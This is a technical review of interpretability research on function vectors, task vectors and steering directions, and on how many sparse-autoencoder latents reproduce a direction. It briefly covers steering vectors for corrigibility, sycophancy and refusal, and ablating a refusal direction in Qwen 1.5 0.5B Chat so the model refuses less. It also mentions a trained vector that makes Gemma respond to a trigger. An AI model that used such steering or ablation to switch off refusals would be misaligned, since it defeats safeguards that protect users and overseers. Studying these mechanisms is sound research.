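These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. On 34 other rules, with no examples, adding the vector gave 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. The choice of heads matters a lot, because adding the plain average activation to GPT-J gave only 9.5% accuracy on the six main rules.

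Antonyms also show that a function vector is more than an offset between words. If adding v turned the vector w for "hot" into the vector w′ for "cold", and also turned "cold" back into "hot", then

w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would do nothing. It doesn't help if the readout picks the nearest word instead of requiring an exact match, for the same reason that adding a constant before a linear readout can't reverse two opposite answers. The function vector must rely on later layers to find each antonym. Consistent with this, its effect fell to almost nothing when Todd and colleagues added it at late layers.

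### A rule or a set of likely answers

A vector can raise accuracy without carrying the rule if it makes the right kind of answer more likely. Suppose a model must label a favorable film review "positive" or "negative". Without examples, it gives "The" a score of 5, "positive" 3 and "negative" 2, so it continues with "The". A vector that adds 4 to the scores of both labels makes "positive" the top answer. The answer is now correct, but the vector contains nothing about how to judge a review.

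Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, give each attention head separate scores for task recognition and task learning. The output layer's vectors for the possible labels span a small subspace. The task recognition score is the length of the head's output after projection onto this subspace, which shows how strongly the head favours the labels as a group. The task learning score is how much the head favours the correct label over the others, divided by the task recognition score.

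The heads that rank high on the first score are often induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. The top 10% of induction heads correspond to roughly the top 20% on the first score but only the top 50% on the second. Yang and colleagues argue that task vectors work because the outputs of heads that rank high on the first score align the model's activation with the set of labels. In their view, a model without examples fails mainly because it lacks this alignment. Their main tests use classification with a few fixed labels, where favouring the labels helps most.

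Todd and colleagues ran a related test on rules with many possible answers. They used the logit lens to see which tokens each function vector promotes. The capital-city vector promotes "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", while the antonym vector promotes words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate". The researchers then built new vectors that copy only the top 100 tokens each original promotes and their proportions.

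| Rule | Original vector | Vector rebuilt from top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| Capital letters | 70.5% | 5.7% |

Much of the capital-city vector's effect may therefore come from favouring names of capitals, so that the model only has to choose the one it associates with the country. The antonym vector can't work this way. Rebuilding it from all 50,000 tokens did recover 39.6%, but matching that many scores almost determines the vector, which has far fewer coordinates than that.

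The antonym vector also raised GPT-J's rate of correct antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7% when the prompt was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". Synonyms and antonyms are the same kinds of words, so the vector probably doesn't work just by favouring a set of outputs.

As with the Tokyo vector, the tokens a vector promotes most don't reliably show whether it will work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) computed vectors for 12 rules in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, taking the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without examples. Some vectors that gave over 90% accuracy promoted only incoherent tokens. But the test prompts already stated the rule, as in "The opposite of X is", so these vectors may have needed only to strengthen an instruction. Accuracy with steering also correlated at 0.72–0.87 with accuracy without it. Steering toward the same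 rule could work in one model and fail in another. For naming a word's category, it reached 90.2% accuracy in the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 8.5% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

### How much of the vector is prompt format

A function vector is a sum of average outputs, with nothing subtracted, so it can include anything the prompts have in common. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven relations from three kinds of prompt: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, even though they covered different relations.

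In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Steering with the antonym vector from English prompts raised this by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely.

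Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. These vectors were usually weaker than function vectors when the formats matched, and they came from almost entirely different heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also identifies another kind of task representation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from heads that hardly overlap with the function-vector heads.

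This conflicts less with Todd and colleagues than it seems to, because the 20 other templates they tried were all open-ended. Those templates reduced GPT-J's average accuracy without examples to 40.0%. Subtracting the average vector for other rules in the same format should remove much of the shared part. It would be sensible to do this before looking for the rule in a sparse autoencoder, because the format would otherwise contribute latents of its own.

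### Adding function vectors

If function vectors represent parts of a procedure, adding and subtracting them should combine those parts. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists of words. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country", they computed

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

where "Copy" means repeating the item unchanged. They compared this with examples in the prompt and with a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task.

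| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

Choosing an item and transforming it seem partly separate in GPT-J, since the combined vector beat the extracted one on four of these five tasks. But the combined vector still failed on most of them in absolute terms. Compared with prompting with ten examples, it did best on capitals, the rule for which favouring a set of outputs already explains a lot.

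### Only some tokens carry a usable copy

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that the task vector did not improve steadily from token to token in prompts with many examples. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts alternated between "Q:" and "A:", and they repeated the copying procedure at each of these formatting tokens.

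For most rules, only the vector taken from the colon immediately before the answer worked in a new prompt. Transfer from the other formatting tokens was close to zero, although a linear classifier could identify the rule almost perfectly from any of them. This is another case in which a rule can be read from activations that don't steer the model. A researcher who swept every layer at the wrong token would probably conclude that the model had no usable vector for the rule.

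For 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from the final colon improved as the prompt included more examples. The two exceptions involved counting, such as counting the fruits among three words. Even with 32 examples, their vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that one copied activation may not capture or restart.

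They also tested prompts that apply different rules to different words. The vector from the final colon mainly restored the first rule. Representations of later rules formed at the commas before their answers, but inserting these alone didn't restore the full task either. A search for one direction at one position would miss part of such a rule, even at the best layer.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) makes the stronger claim that replacing one activation never transfers a rule in Llama 3.2 3B. But it tested the last token of the examples and the first token of the query, not the final token before the answer, where the other studies found working vectors. Replacing the activations on all example tokens at layer 8 transferred one rule in 96% of cases. Replacing only those on the example answers had an average success rate of 16.7% over 56 pairs of rules. Changing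 so many tokens is close to swapping in a different set of examples, so it is weak evidence about whether the rule has a compact representation.

### How the vectors form

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that a prompt's function vector is roughly a sum of vectors from the individual examples, and that attention gives more weight to examples that make the rule clear. For instance, if a prompt contains "sheep → sheep" and "cat → cats", only the second distinguishes making plurals from copying.

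Examples may activate a procedure that is already in the weights. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies a rule for ABA patterns and finds the same three-stage circuit with one example as with more, even though accuracy with one example is only 17%. With no examples, one fixed vector could roughly replace one stage, but only if a later stage was available to read it.

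Small models trained from scratch give some idea of how task vectors arise during training. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds them in small transformers trained on linear regression problems. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trains models on sequences from K random processes, each with its own probabilities for the next symbol. As training continues, the task vector's information about which process produced the sequence grows towards log₂ K bits, enough to identify one process out of K. Inserting a vector from another process's sequence makes the model predict according to that process.

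Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for training to produce task vectors in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In a simplified transformer, task vectors don't improve predictions when all the examples are intact, but they help when training randomly deletes tokens, because they preserve a summary of the examples. All of this evidence comes from small models and artificial data, and pretraining on ordinary text may produce task vectors for other reasons.

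### Function vectors and in-context vectors

An in-context vector can also replace examples. Researchers compute it from differences between activations on contrasting texts, such as a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite, and add it at every layer. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) calls this method top-down because it starts from overall activity, and calls function vectors bottom-up because they start from individual attention heads.

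In Llama 2 7B Chat, function vectors did better than in-context vectors on antonyms, synonyms, capital letters and capital cities. In-context vectors did better at removing toxicity and making negative text positive, and function vectors pushed the model the wrong way on the latter task. Function vectors worked best on tasks where replacing a few attention heads had a large effect, which supports the idea that broad changes in style don't depend on a few heads.

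Brumley and colleagues' comparison gave in-context vectors an advantage over function vectors. They tuned the strength of the in-context vectors and tried several sets of examples, but added function vectors at one fixed layer and strength. Moving the function vector to the middle of the model improved its average result on the two style tasks by 10.4%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21.4%. Part of the gap on these tasks therefore comes from where they added the function vectors. On the word tasks, in-context vectors still did worse despite the tuning, so that result is more secure.

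### Can one vector carry a two-way swap?

Dong and colleagues prove a limit on task vectors, but in a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. Their conjecture is that an inserted task vector acts as a single example, with an input xᵥ and an output yᵥ that are weighted sums of the original inputs and outputs. For a new input x, such a model predicts

ŷ = (xᵥ·x) yᵥ

This is a rank-one map, so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector, yᵥ. If the map turns x into y and y back into x, both are multiples of yᵥ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the map twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The map can therefore swap x only with itself or with −x.

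One test of the prediction used Llama 7B and prompts that mixed both directions of a rule, such as "a → A, B → b". The results in the first three columns come from using a task vector.

| Rule | Forward | Backward | Both directions mixed | Mixed, with examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
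| Present to past | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |

Letter case gives the clearest result. The model solved the mixed rule perfectly from examples. With the task vector, it usually produced the right letter but got the case wrong about half the time. For present and past tense, the mixed rule was hard for the model even with examples.

The proof doesn't explain these failures well, because it also rules out a task that worked. If every prediction is a multiple of one vector, the map generally can't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", yet the task vector did this with 91% accuracy. Later layers of a real model evidently contribute knowledge that the simplified model lacks, and the proof doesn't limit what those layers can do.

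Antonyms are an exception to the failures, at 73% with the task vector and 83% with examples. Dong and colleagues explain this by treating a word and its opposite as x and −x. Another explanation may be that "give the opposite" is a single familiar rule that works in both directions, whereas swapping case requires the model to check each letter and choose between two rules. A fixed vector can sometimes produce such a choice, as with the trained vector that made Gemma respond to a trigger.

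Dong and colleagues also tried inserting several task vectors, one at each arrow in a prompt with examples. In Llama 13B, this raised accuracy on mixed rules only from 60.4% to 61.8% with one example, and from 70.4% to 72.5% with four. A more direct test would train a single vector to swap case and try it on new words. If that worked, the limit would come from copying the vector from a prompt rather than from what one vector can make the model do.

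## Measuring how many latents carry a direction

Once a layer sweep has found a direction that steers a rule, a researcher can count how many latents from that layer's SAE it takes to reproduce the direction. Different measures can give different counts for the same direction in the same SAE. The measures that need the least compute compare vectors without running the model, while the one that needs the most steers with the latents and checks the model's answers.

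### Same layer, same site

An SAE's decoder vectors describe activations from one place in the model, often the residual stream but sometimes the output of a single attention or MLP block. Vectors from all these places have the same number of entries, so one can compute the cosine between a direction from layer 13 and a decoder vector from layer 20. But the model may represent the same concept along different directions at the two layers, in which case a low cosine is not evidence that the SAE missed anything.

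Layer numbers can also be ambiguous, because some SAEs use the residual stream before a block and others use it after. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained SAEs on the stream just before layer 13 of a small Qwen model and computed their steering direction at the same point. An SAE trained on the stream after layer 13 would have been one block later than the direction.

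*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) matches latents across layers by cosine similarity because this requires only the SAEs' weights, not data. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how much this method misses in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They looked for cases where a latent in the residual stream after layer 7 and a latent in layer 8's MLP output jointly predicted a latent in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and called the effect strong if the target latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

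In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases, neither of the two source latents had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. In Gemma 3 4B the figure was 53.6%, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates there. In Pythia, when the MLP latent's cosine with the target reached 0.7, the effect was strong in 70.2% of cases, compared with 14.5% overall. So a match across layers is decent evidence of a connection, but the lack of a match is very weak evidence against one. If no SAE exists at the best steering layer, it is safer to recompute the direction at a layer that has one and check that it still steers.

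### The highest cosine

The simplest measure is the highest cosine between the direction r and any decoder vector dᵢ, with both scaled to length one:

best match = maximum over i of r·dᵢ

A large dictionary produces a fairly good match by luck. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions usually have cosines close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.021, but the best of n random decoder vectors in d dimensions has a cosine of roughly

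√(2 ln n / d)

For an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the best cosine expected from random vectors is √(2 × 9.70 / 2304), or about 0.09. With a million latents it rises to 0.11. A best cosine of 0.1 is therefore no evidence of a match, while 0.3 is far above chance.

Random vectors are a lenient baseline, though, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, computed difference-in-means directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2 small and found the latent nearest to each. The same latent was nearest for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with absolute cosines of 0.30 to 0.70. In a model that small, a random vector and its nearest latent would have a cosine of only about 0.16. A better baseline is the best cosine for directions computed the same way from irrelevant pairs of prompts,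 similar to the nonsense prompts that Ding and Zhang used as a control for ablation.

Researchers often count two vectors as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does when comparing latents from different SAEs. This threshold is loose. The share of a direction's squared length that a latent accounts for is the square of their cosine, so a latent at 0.7 accounts for only 49%.

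The highest cosine is also a poor measure when a direction is spread over several latents. Suppose it is an equal sum of k decoder vectors at right angles to each other:

r = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / √k

Dividing by √k gives r length one, and the cosine of r with each of the k vectors is 1/√k. This cosine is 0.5 for 4 latents, 0.2 for 25 and 0.1 for 100. At about 120 latents, the best cosine is no higher than chance, even though the SAE contains the whole direction.

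The full list of cosines can still show that a direction is spread across many latents. For random vectors, a cosine of 0.1 is 4.8 standard deviations above zero. A set of 16,384 random vectors would rarely produce even one cosine that high, so chance can't explain a hundred of them.

### The participation number

It helps to have one figure for how widely a direction is spread. If a decomposition gives latent i the coefficient cᵢ, the participation number is

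(Σcᵢ²)² / Σcᵢ⁴

For an equal sum of k orthogonal decoder vectors, each coefficient is 1/√k. The squares add up to 1 and the fourth powers to k × 1/k² = 1/k, so the participation number is k. When the coefficients are unequal, small ones count for less, so three latents with coefficients of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 have a participation number of 0.98²/0.48, or 2.0.

The coefficients should come from a sparse decomposition, not from raw cosines with every latent. Suppose a direction matches one decoder vector perfectly and has only chance cosines with the other 16,383. The squares of those chance cosines add up to about 16,384/2,304, or 7.1, compared with 1 for the perfect match. The participation number is then 8.1²/1.01, or about 65, even though a single latent reproduces the direction exactly.

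How a researcher computes the direction also affects the count. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained linear probes on latent values to predict traits such as autonomy, then decoded each probe's weights into a steering vector. The probes used ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. If two latents always have the same value, giving each a weight of 0.5 predicts as well as giving one a weight of 1 and halves the penalty. Ridge regression therefore spreads weight over similar latents even when one alone would predict as well.

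The count also depends on the particular SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, were shared with SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. A direction that needs one latent in one SAE may therefore need several in another trained on the same data.

### Encoding the steering vector

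Using an SAE's encoder to turn a steering vector into latent values gives misleading results, and Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They computed a corrigibility vector for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by taking the paired difference in means over 290 pairs of two-option answers. Steering worked best at layer 14 on 50 held-out questions, so they encoded the vector with a Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. The SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 173 are active on an average token.

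For comparison, they encoded a vector of zeros. The five strongest latents were almost the same for both vectors, even though a vector of zeros contains no information and a sensible decomposition of it would have no active latents.

| Latent | Value for the corrigibility vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
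| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The cause is the encoder's constant, b_enc, which is all that remains when the input is zero. The steering vector is much shorter than any normal activation at that layer, so b_enc also accounts for most of the encoder's output when the vector is the input. The vector contributes only about 6 (95.04 − 89.06) for latent 4888 and 0.4 for latent 15603.

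Latent 12695 is the exception. Its value for the zero vector can't be above 10.74, the lowest value in that vector's top five, so at least 11.9 of its 22.64 comes from the steering vector. But it ranks only third, behind latents 4888 and 15603. Those two also ranked first and second for the other six behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested, which included sycophancy, refusal and hallucination and were taken from Panickssery and colleagues' study.

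Making the vector longer doesn't fix the problem, even though it makes b_enc smaller by comparison. Normal activations share a component that is present regardless of topic. Along latent 4888 this component is strongly negative, and the encoder's constant of about +86 cancels it, which leaves values near zero on ordinary text. The steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the subtraction removes the shared component, and scaling the vector can't restore it to cancel the constant. Multiplying the vector by ten raises its contribution from 6 to 60, and latent 4888 rises to about 149.

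The other problem is that an SAE's latent values can't be negative, but a difference between two sets of activations should include latents that the rule turns down as well as those it turns up. Of the latents that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. Of the 100 latents with the largest differences, 44 to 58 had negative differences, depending on the behaviour. The encoder can only give these latents a value of zero, which makes them look irrelevant.

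Mayne and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the steering vector works by pushing latents down. The 51.2% doesn't establish that, because many latents would differ between any two sets of prompts, and about half of those differences would be negative even if none of them mattered. Showing that the negative differences matter requires steering with and without them.

A negative coefficient can also make an unrelated latent look active. Latent 14004 fires on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector points away from it. Its cosine with latent 3517 is −0.82, so moving 10 units away from latent 14004 also means moving 8.2 units towards latent 3517. The encoder then activates latent 3517, although it rarely fires on either set of prompts. Mayne and colleagues add that both descriptions of the vector may be right in different contexts. Adding the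 vector reduces latent 14004 on a token where that latent is active, but might activate latent 3517 on another token.

The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the SAE was trained mainly on the base version while the vectors came from the chat version. But the argument about the constant doesn't depend on those details, and the zero-vector check takes seconds to repeat on any SAE.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the mismatch by training an SAE on steering vectors, with no constant in the decoder. The latents then describe what the steering vectors have in common. They don't show whether an SAE trained on the model's activations contains a given direction, and the coefficients still can't be negative.

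### Subtracting the codes

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations first and subtracting afterwards, so that the encoder only ever receives normal inputs. The latent values for an activation are its code. If f̄₁ is the average code with the rule and f̄₀ the average without it, the difference in means splits exactly into two parts:

μ₁ − μ₀ = W_dec (f̄₁ − f̄₀) + (ē₁ − ē₀)

Here ē₁ and ē₀ are the average reconstruction errors. The decoder's constant cancels. The difference f̄₁ − f̄₀ gives each latent a signed coefficient, which would be negative for latent 14004 and near zero for latent 3517. The last term is the part of the direction that the SAE does not reconstruct.

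That last term can be large. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so an error that is small relative to an activation may be large relative to the difference between two averages. Averaging over more prompts reduces random errors but not errors that differ consistently between the two groups.

A steering experiment in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* provides some evidence, which the 51.2% could not, that negative coefficients can matter a great deal, at least for the topic of weddings. The steering vector was the activation on "I talk about weddings constantly" minus the activation on "I do not talk about weddings constantly", in GPT-2 XL. Rebuilding it from the difference between the two codes gave a vector that steered worse at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. The researchers then used only the ten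 strongest latents from the positive prompt. Adding the top three or five from the negative prompt improved the steering drastically, although the team wasn't sure why.

Kissane and colleagues used code subtraction to count the latents needed to reconstruct a direction. They ranked the latents by the absolute value of their coefficients, kept the top k, and used linear regression to refit those k coefficients to the original direction. A plot of the remaining error against k shows how many latents are needed. When they applied this method to refusal, the result depended heavily on the text used to train the SAE.

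The method works directly only for a difference in means, because it needs two groups of activations to compare. A vector from gradient descent or DAS doesn't come with two such groups, but one could encode ordinary activations with and without the vector added, then average the change in the codes. The result would depend on the steering strength, because adding a small multiple of the vector may not raise a latent above its threshold.

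### Rebuilding the direction from k latents

Sparse approximation discards the encoder and searches the dictionary directly. It looks for the coefficients c that minimise

‖v − W_dec c‖², with at most k nonzero entries in c

Finding the best set exactly isn't feasible for a large dictionary, so researchers use greedy methods. Matching pursuit works as follows.

1. Start with the whole vector as the remainder.
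2. Find the decoder vector with the largest inner product with the remainder, ignoring the sign.
3. Use that inner product as the latent's coefficient and subtract its contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat until k latents have a coefficient.

The earlier toy dictionary has decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the vector (3.2, 4.1), matching pursuit picks latent 3 first, with a coefficient of 5.2, which leaves (0.08, −0.06). It then uses latents 1 and 2 to remove the rest, so it uses three latents when two are enough. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen coefficients at each step. After picking latents 3 and 1, it sets their coefficients to 5.125 and 0.125, which reproduces the vector exactly.

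Gradient pursuit is a cheaper version of this refitting that runs well on the chips used for neural networks. Let e be the remainder and g the inner products of the chosen latents with e, with zero for all other latents. Each step updates the coefficients to

c + s·g, where s = (W_dec g · e) / ‖W_dec g‖²

This s is the step size that shrinks the remainder most. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the result as a practical upper bound on how well any encoder could use the same dictionary.

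Google DeepMind designed its version of gradient pursuit for activations, so it resets negative coefficients to zero. This brings back the sign problem, and decomposing a steering vector therefore requires a version that allows negative coefficients. In the toy dictionary, 0.8 of latent 1 minus 0.6 of latent 2 gives the direction (0.8, −0.6) exactly. If negative coefficients are reset to zero, only latent 1 can be used, and it accounts for 64% of the direction's squared length.

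Enough latents can approximate any direction, so a close approximation isn't necessarily meaningful. By a rough calculation for 16,384 random decoder vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the greedy method would reach a cosine of about 0.3 with a random target using 20 latents, and about 0.6 using 100. A direction's cosine should therefore be compared with those of random vectors, or of directions from irrelevant prompts, at the same k.

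In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for two classes of image, such as farm scenes and pizza. They trained the latents' coefficients and a mask that switches latents on or off, balancing cosine similarity to the vector against the number of latents used. Fewer than 100 latents approximated the steering vectors well, while random vectors were much harder to approximate. Latents with positive coefficients fired on images of the target class, and those with negative coefficients fired on images of the original class.

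They also steered with the approximations, and as few as 20 latents worked about as well as the full vector when another model rated the outputs for content and coherence. Pizza is a topic rather than a rule, so later layers had less to compute than they would for antonyms.

### The share of the steering effect

Steering with the rebuilt vector is the most direct measure. Let v_k be the vector rebuilt from k latents and F the flip rate:

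recovery(k) = (F with v_k − F unsteered) / (F with v − F unsteered)

Suppose 4% of answers follow the new rule without steering and 84% do with the original vector. If steering with the best latent gives 24%, that latent recovers 20/80, or 25%, of the effect. If ten latents give 76%, they recover 90%. The value is close to 100% at k = 1 when recovery is single-latent, but only at a larger k when it is distributed. It can exceed 100% if the latents leave out part of the original vector that was interfering with the rule.

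Comparing steering with one latent to steering with several requires vectors of comparable strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds several unit-length decoder vectors, each with the same multiplier. The sum of three nearly perpendicular unit vectors has length of about √3, which makes the combined intervention about 73% stronger than any one of them alone. Without a correction, three latents could steer better than one only because their combined vector is longer. A researcher can scale every vector to the same length, or tune the strength of each on validation prompts under the same fluency limit.

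"Best" also needs a definition. An SAE with 16,384 latents has more than 700 billion possible sets of three, too many to test. Ranking latents by coefficient takes little compute but assumes that a large coefficient means a large effect. Ranking them by their individual flip rates avoids that assumption but misses combinations. For example, if every answer flips only after a shift of 1 along some coordinate, and two latents each provide 0.6, neither latent flips any answer alone, but together they flip all of them. With either ranking, picking the best of thousands of latents on 50 prompts inflates the score by chance even more than picking the best of 32 layers does, so the final score has to come from new prompts.

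*Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out that adding α along one decoder vector also moves the activation by about α·c along any other decoder vector whose cosine similarity with the first is c. So if steering with one latent recovers the whole effect, some of that effect may come from latents with similar decoder vectors. It would also be worth steering with v − v_k, the part of the direction that the chosen latents don't cover. If that also flips many answers, the direction contains a second way to produce the same behaviour.

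### When geometry and effect disagree

Suppose f, n and g are orthogonal unit decoder vectors, and only the one that drives the rule affects later layers. The table shows how far each steering vector, at strength 1, moves the activation along that decoder vector.

| Direction v | Driver of the rule | Cosine of f with v | Participation number | Push from v | Push from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
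| 0.6f + 0.8n | f | 0.60 | 1.9 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.95f + 0.31g | g | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0 |

For the direction 0.6f + 0.8n, latent f falls below the usual 0.7 threshold, yet it steers 1.67 times as strongly as the original direction because none of its length goes into n. For 0.95f + 0.31g, latent f matches the direction almost perfectly, but steering with it has no effect. A sparse approximation with one latent would choose f and leave an error of only about 10% of the squared length, and only a steering test would show that this 10% contained the rule.

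Google DeepMind found something like the first case in GPT-2 XL. The original vector was the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". On the last token of "Anger", the strongest latent responded to anger but made up only 16% of the summed latent values. Adding its decoder vector alone produced continuations with more angry words than the original vector did, for the same damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Counting angry words measures tone, so this too is evidence about a tone and not a rule.

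Yap reports a pair of vectors resembling the second case. Probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools, trained on the same SAE, fitted about equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). The tool-use vector increased the number of tool calls by 0.39 standard deviations, while the risk-taking vector only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. However, with 50 scenarios per condition, the standard error on that 0.39 is about 0.2, so the evidence that the two vectors differ is weaker than it looks.

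Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Bal tested the gap in a toy model where they are known. The model has 8 dimensions for 32 features and represents 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations, matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity, and counted the feature as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and checked whether its matched latent fired.

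In a well-trained SAE that allowed 4 active latents, all 22 features passed the threshold, but the matched latents of two never fired, despite cosines above 0.999. In a worse SAE that allowed 13 active latents, 18 features passed, and the matched latents of three never fired. The paper's abstract claims that up to 77% of the features that passed had latents that never fired, but that figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 matches, most of which hadn't passed the threshold. The comparable share is 3 of 18, or 17%.

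All five failures have the same cause. The toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, w and −w. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, and a latent fires only on the positive side of its direction. Because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, that latent also counted as a near-perfect match for the opposite feature, on which it can never fire. With signed cosines, none of the five would have passed.

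These latents could still steer. Pushing along the decoder vector with a negative sign changed the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as the others on average. The audit therefore shows that a matching decoder vector doesn't guarantee a latent that detects the concept, but it has no example of a close match that fails to steer. Someone looking for a rule's direction should keep the sign and test the latent in the way they intend to use it, because a latent that never fires when the model applies the rule can't monitor it, even if its decoder vector switches the rule perfectly.

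Bal ran the same audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with the threshold lowered to 0.5. Only 7 of the 83 concept directions had a latent that close, and one of those seven latents never fired on prompts about its concept. With only seven cases, the true share of such latents that never fire on their concept could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

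## What autoencoders have found inside known steering directions

A steering direction can match a single latent in one SAE but require dozens in another, even when both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model. The clearest example is refusal, where the difference came from the text the SAEs were trained on.

### One refusal direction, two autoencoders

Refusal is a good test case because earlier work had already found a direction that controls it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues computed that direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which has 24 layers. They took the difference between the mean last-token activations on harmful and harmless instructions, using 64 pairs. They chose layer 13 without sweeping the layers, because a refusal direction there had steered well in their previous work.

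They then trained two SAEs at that layer, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. On chat data, the chat SAE did only moderately better on the usual quality measures. It explained 81.2% of the variance in the activations with 57 active latents per token, while the web SAE explained 75.4% with 75. The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. The web SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct that direction better than one latent from the chat SAE did.

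The table shows the three latents with the largest coefficients in each SAE. A coefficient is the latent's average value on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones.

| SAE | Latent | Coefficient | Where the latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25840 | 1.55 | End of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 16770 | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
| Chat | 11816 | −0.79 | End of a harmless instruction |
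| Web | 9542 | 1.18 | Often the end of the assistant's response |
| Web | 26531 | 0.99 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| Web | 12276 | −0.84 | End of a harmless instruction |

The coefficients are about the same size in both SAEs, so large coefficients don't show that an SAE represents refusal well. In the web SAE, the latent with the highest cosine to the refusal direction is latent 25271, which is active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and isn't in the table. In the chat SAE, latent 25840 ranks first by both coefficient and cosine. Comparing the two rankings is easy, and a disagreement is a warning that no single latent matches the direction well.

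Kissane and colleagues also ablated the best-matching latent from each SAE and measured refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the chat latent had a slightly larger effect than ablating the original direction, while ablating the web latent had a smaller effect. So a single latent in the chat SAE recovers the direction's effect under ablation. But they didn't test whether adding the latent makes the model refuse, so they have no evidence that the latent is sufficient for refusal. They also trained only one SAE on each dataset. Since SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, a second chat SAE might split the same direction among several latents.

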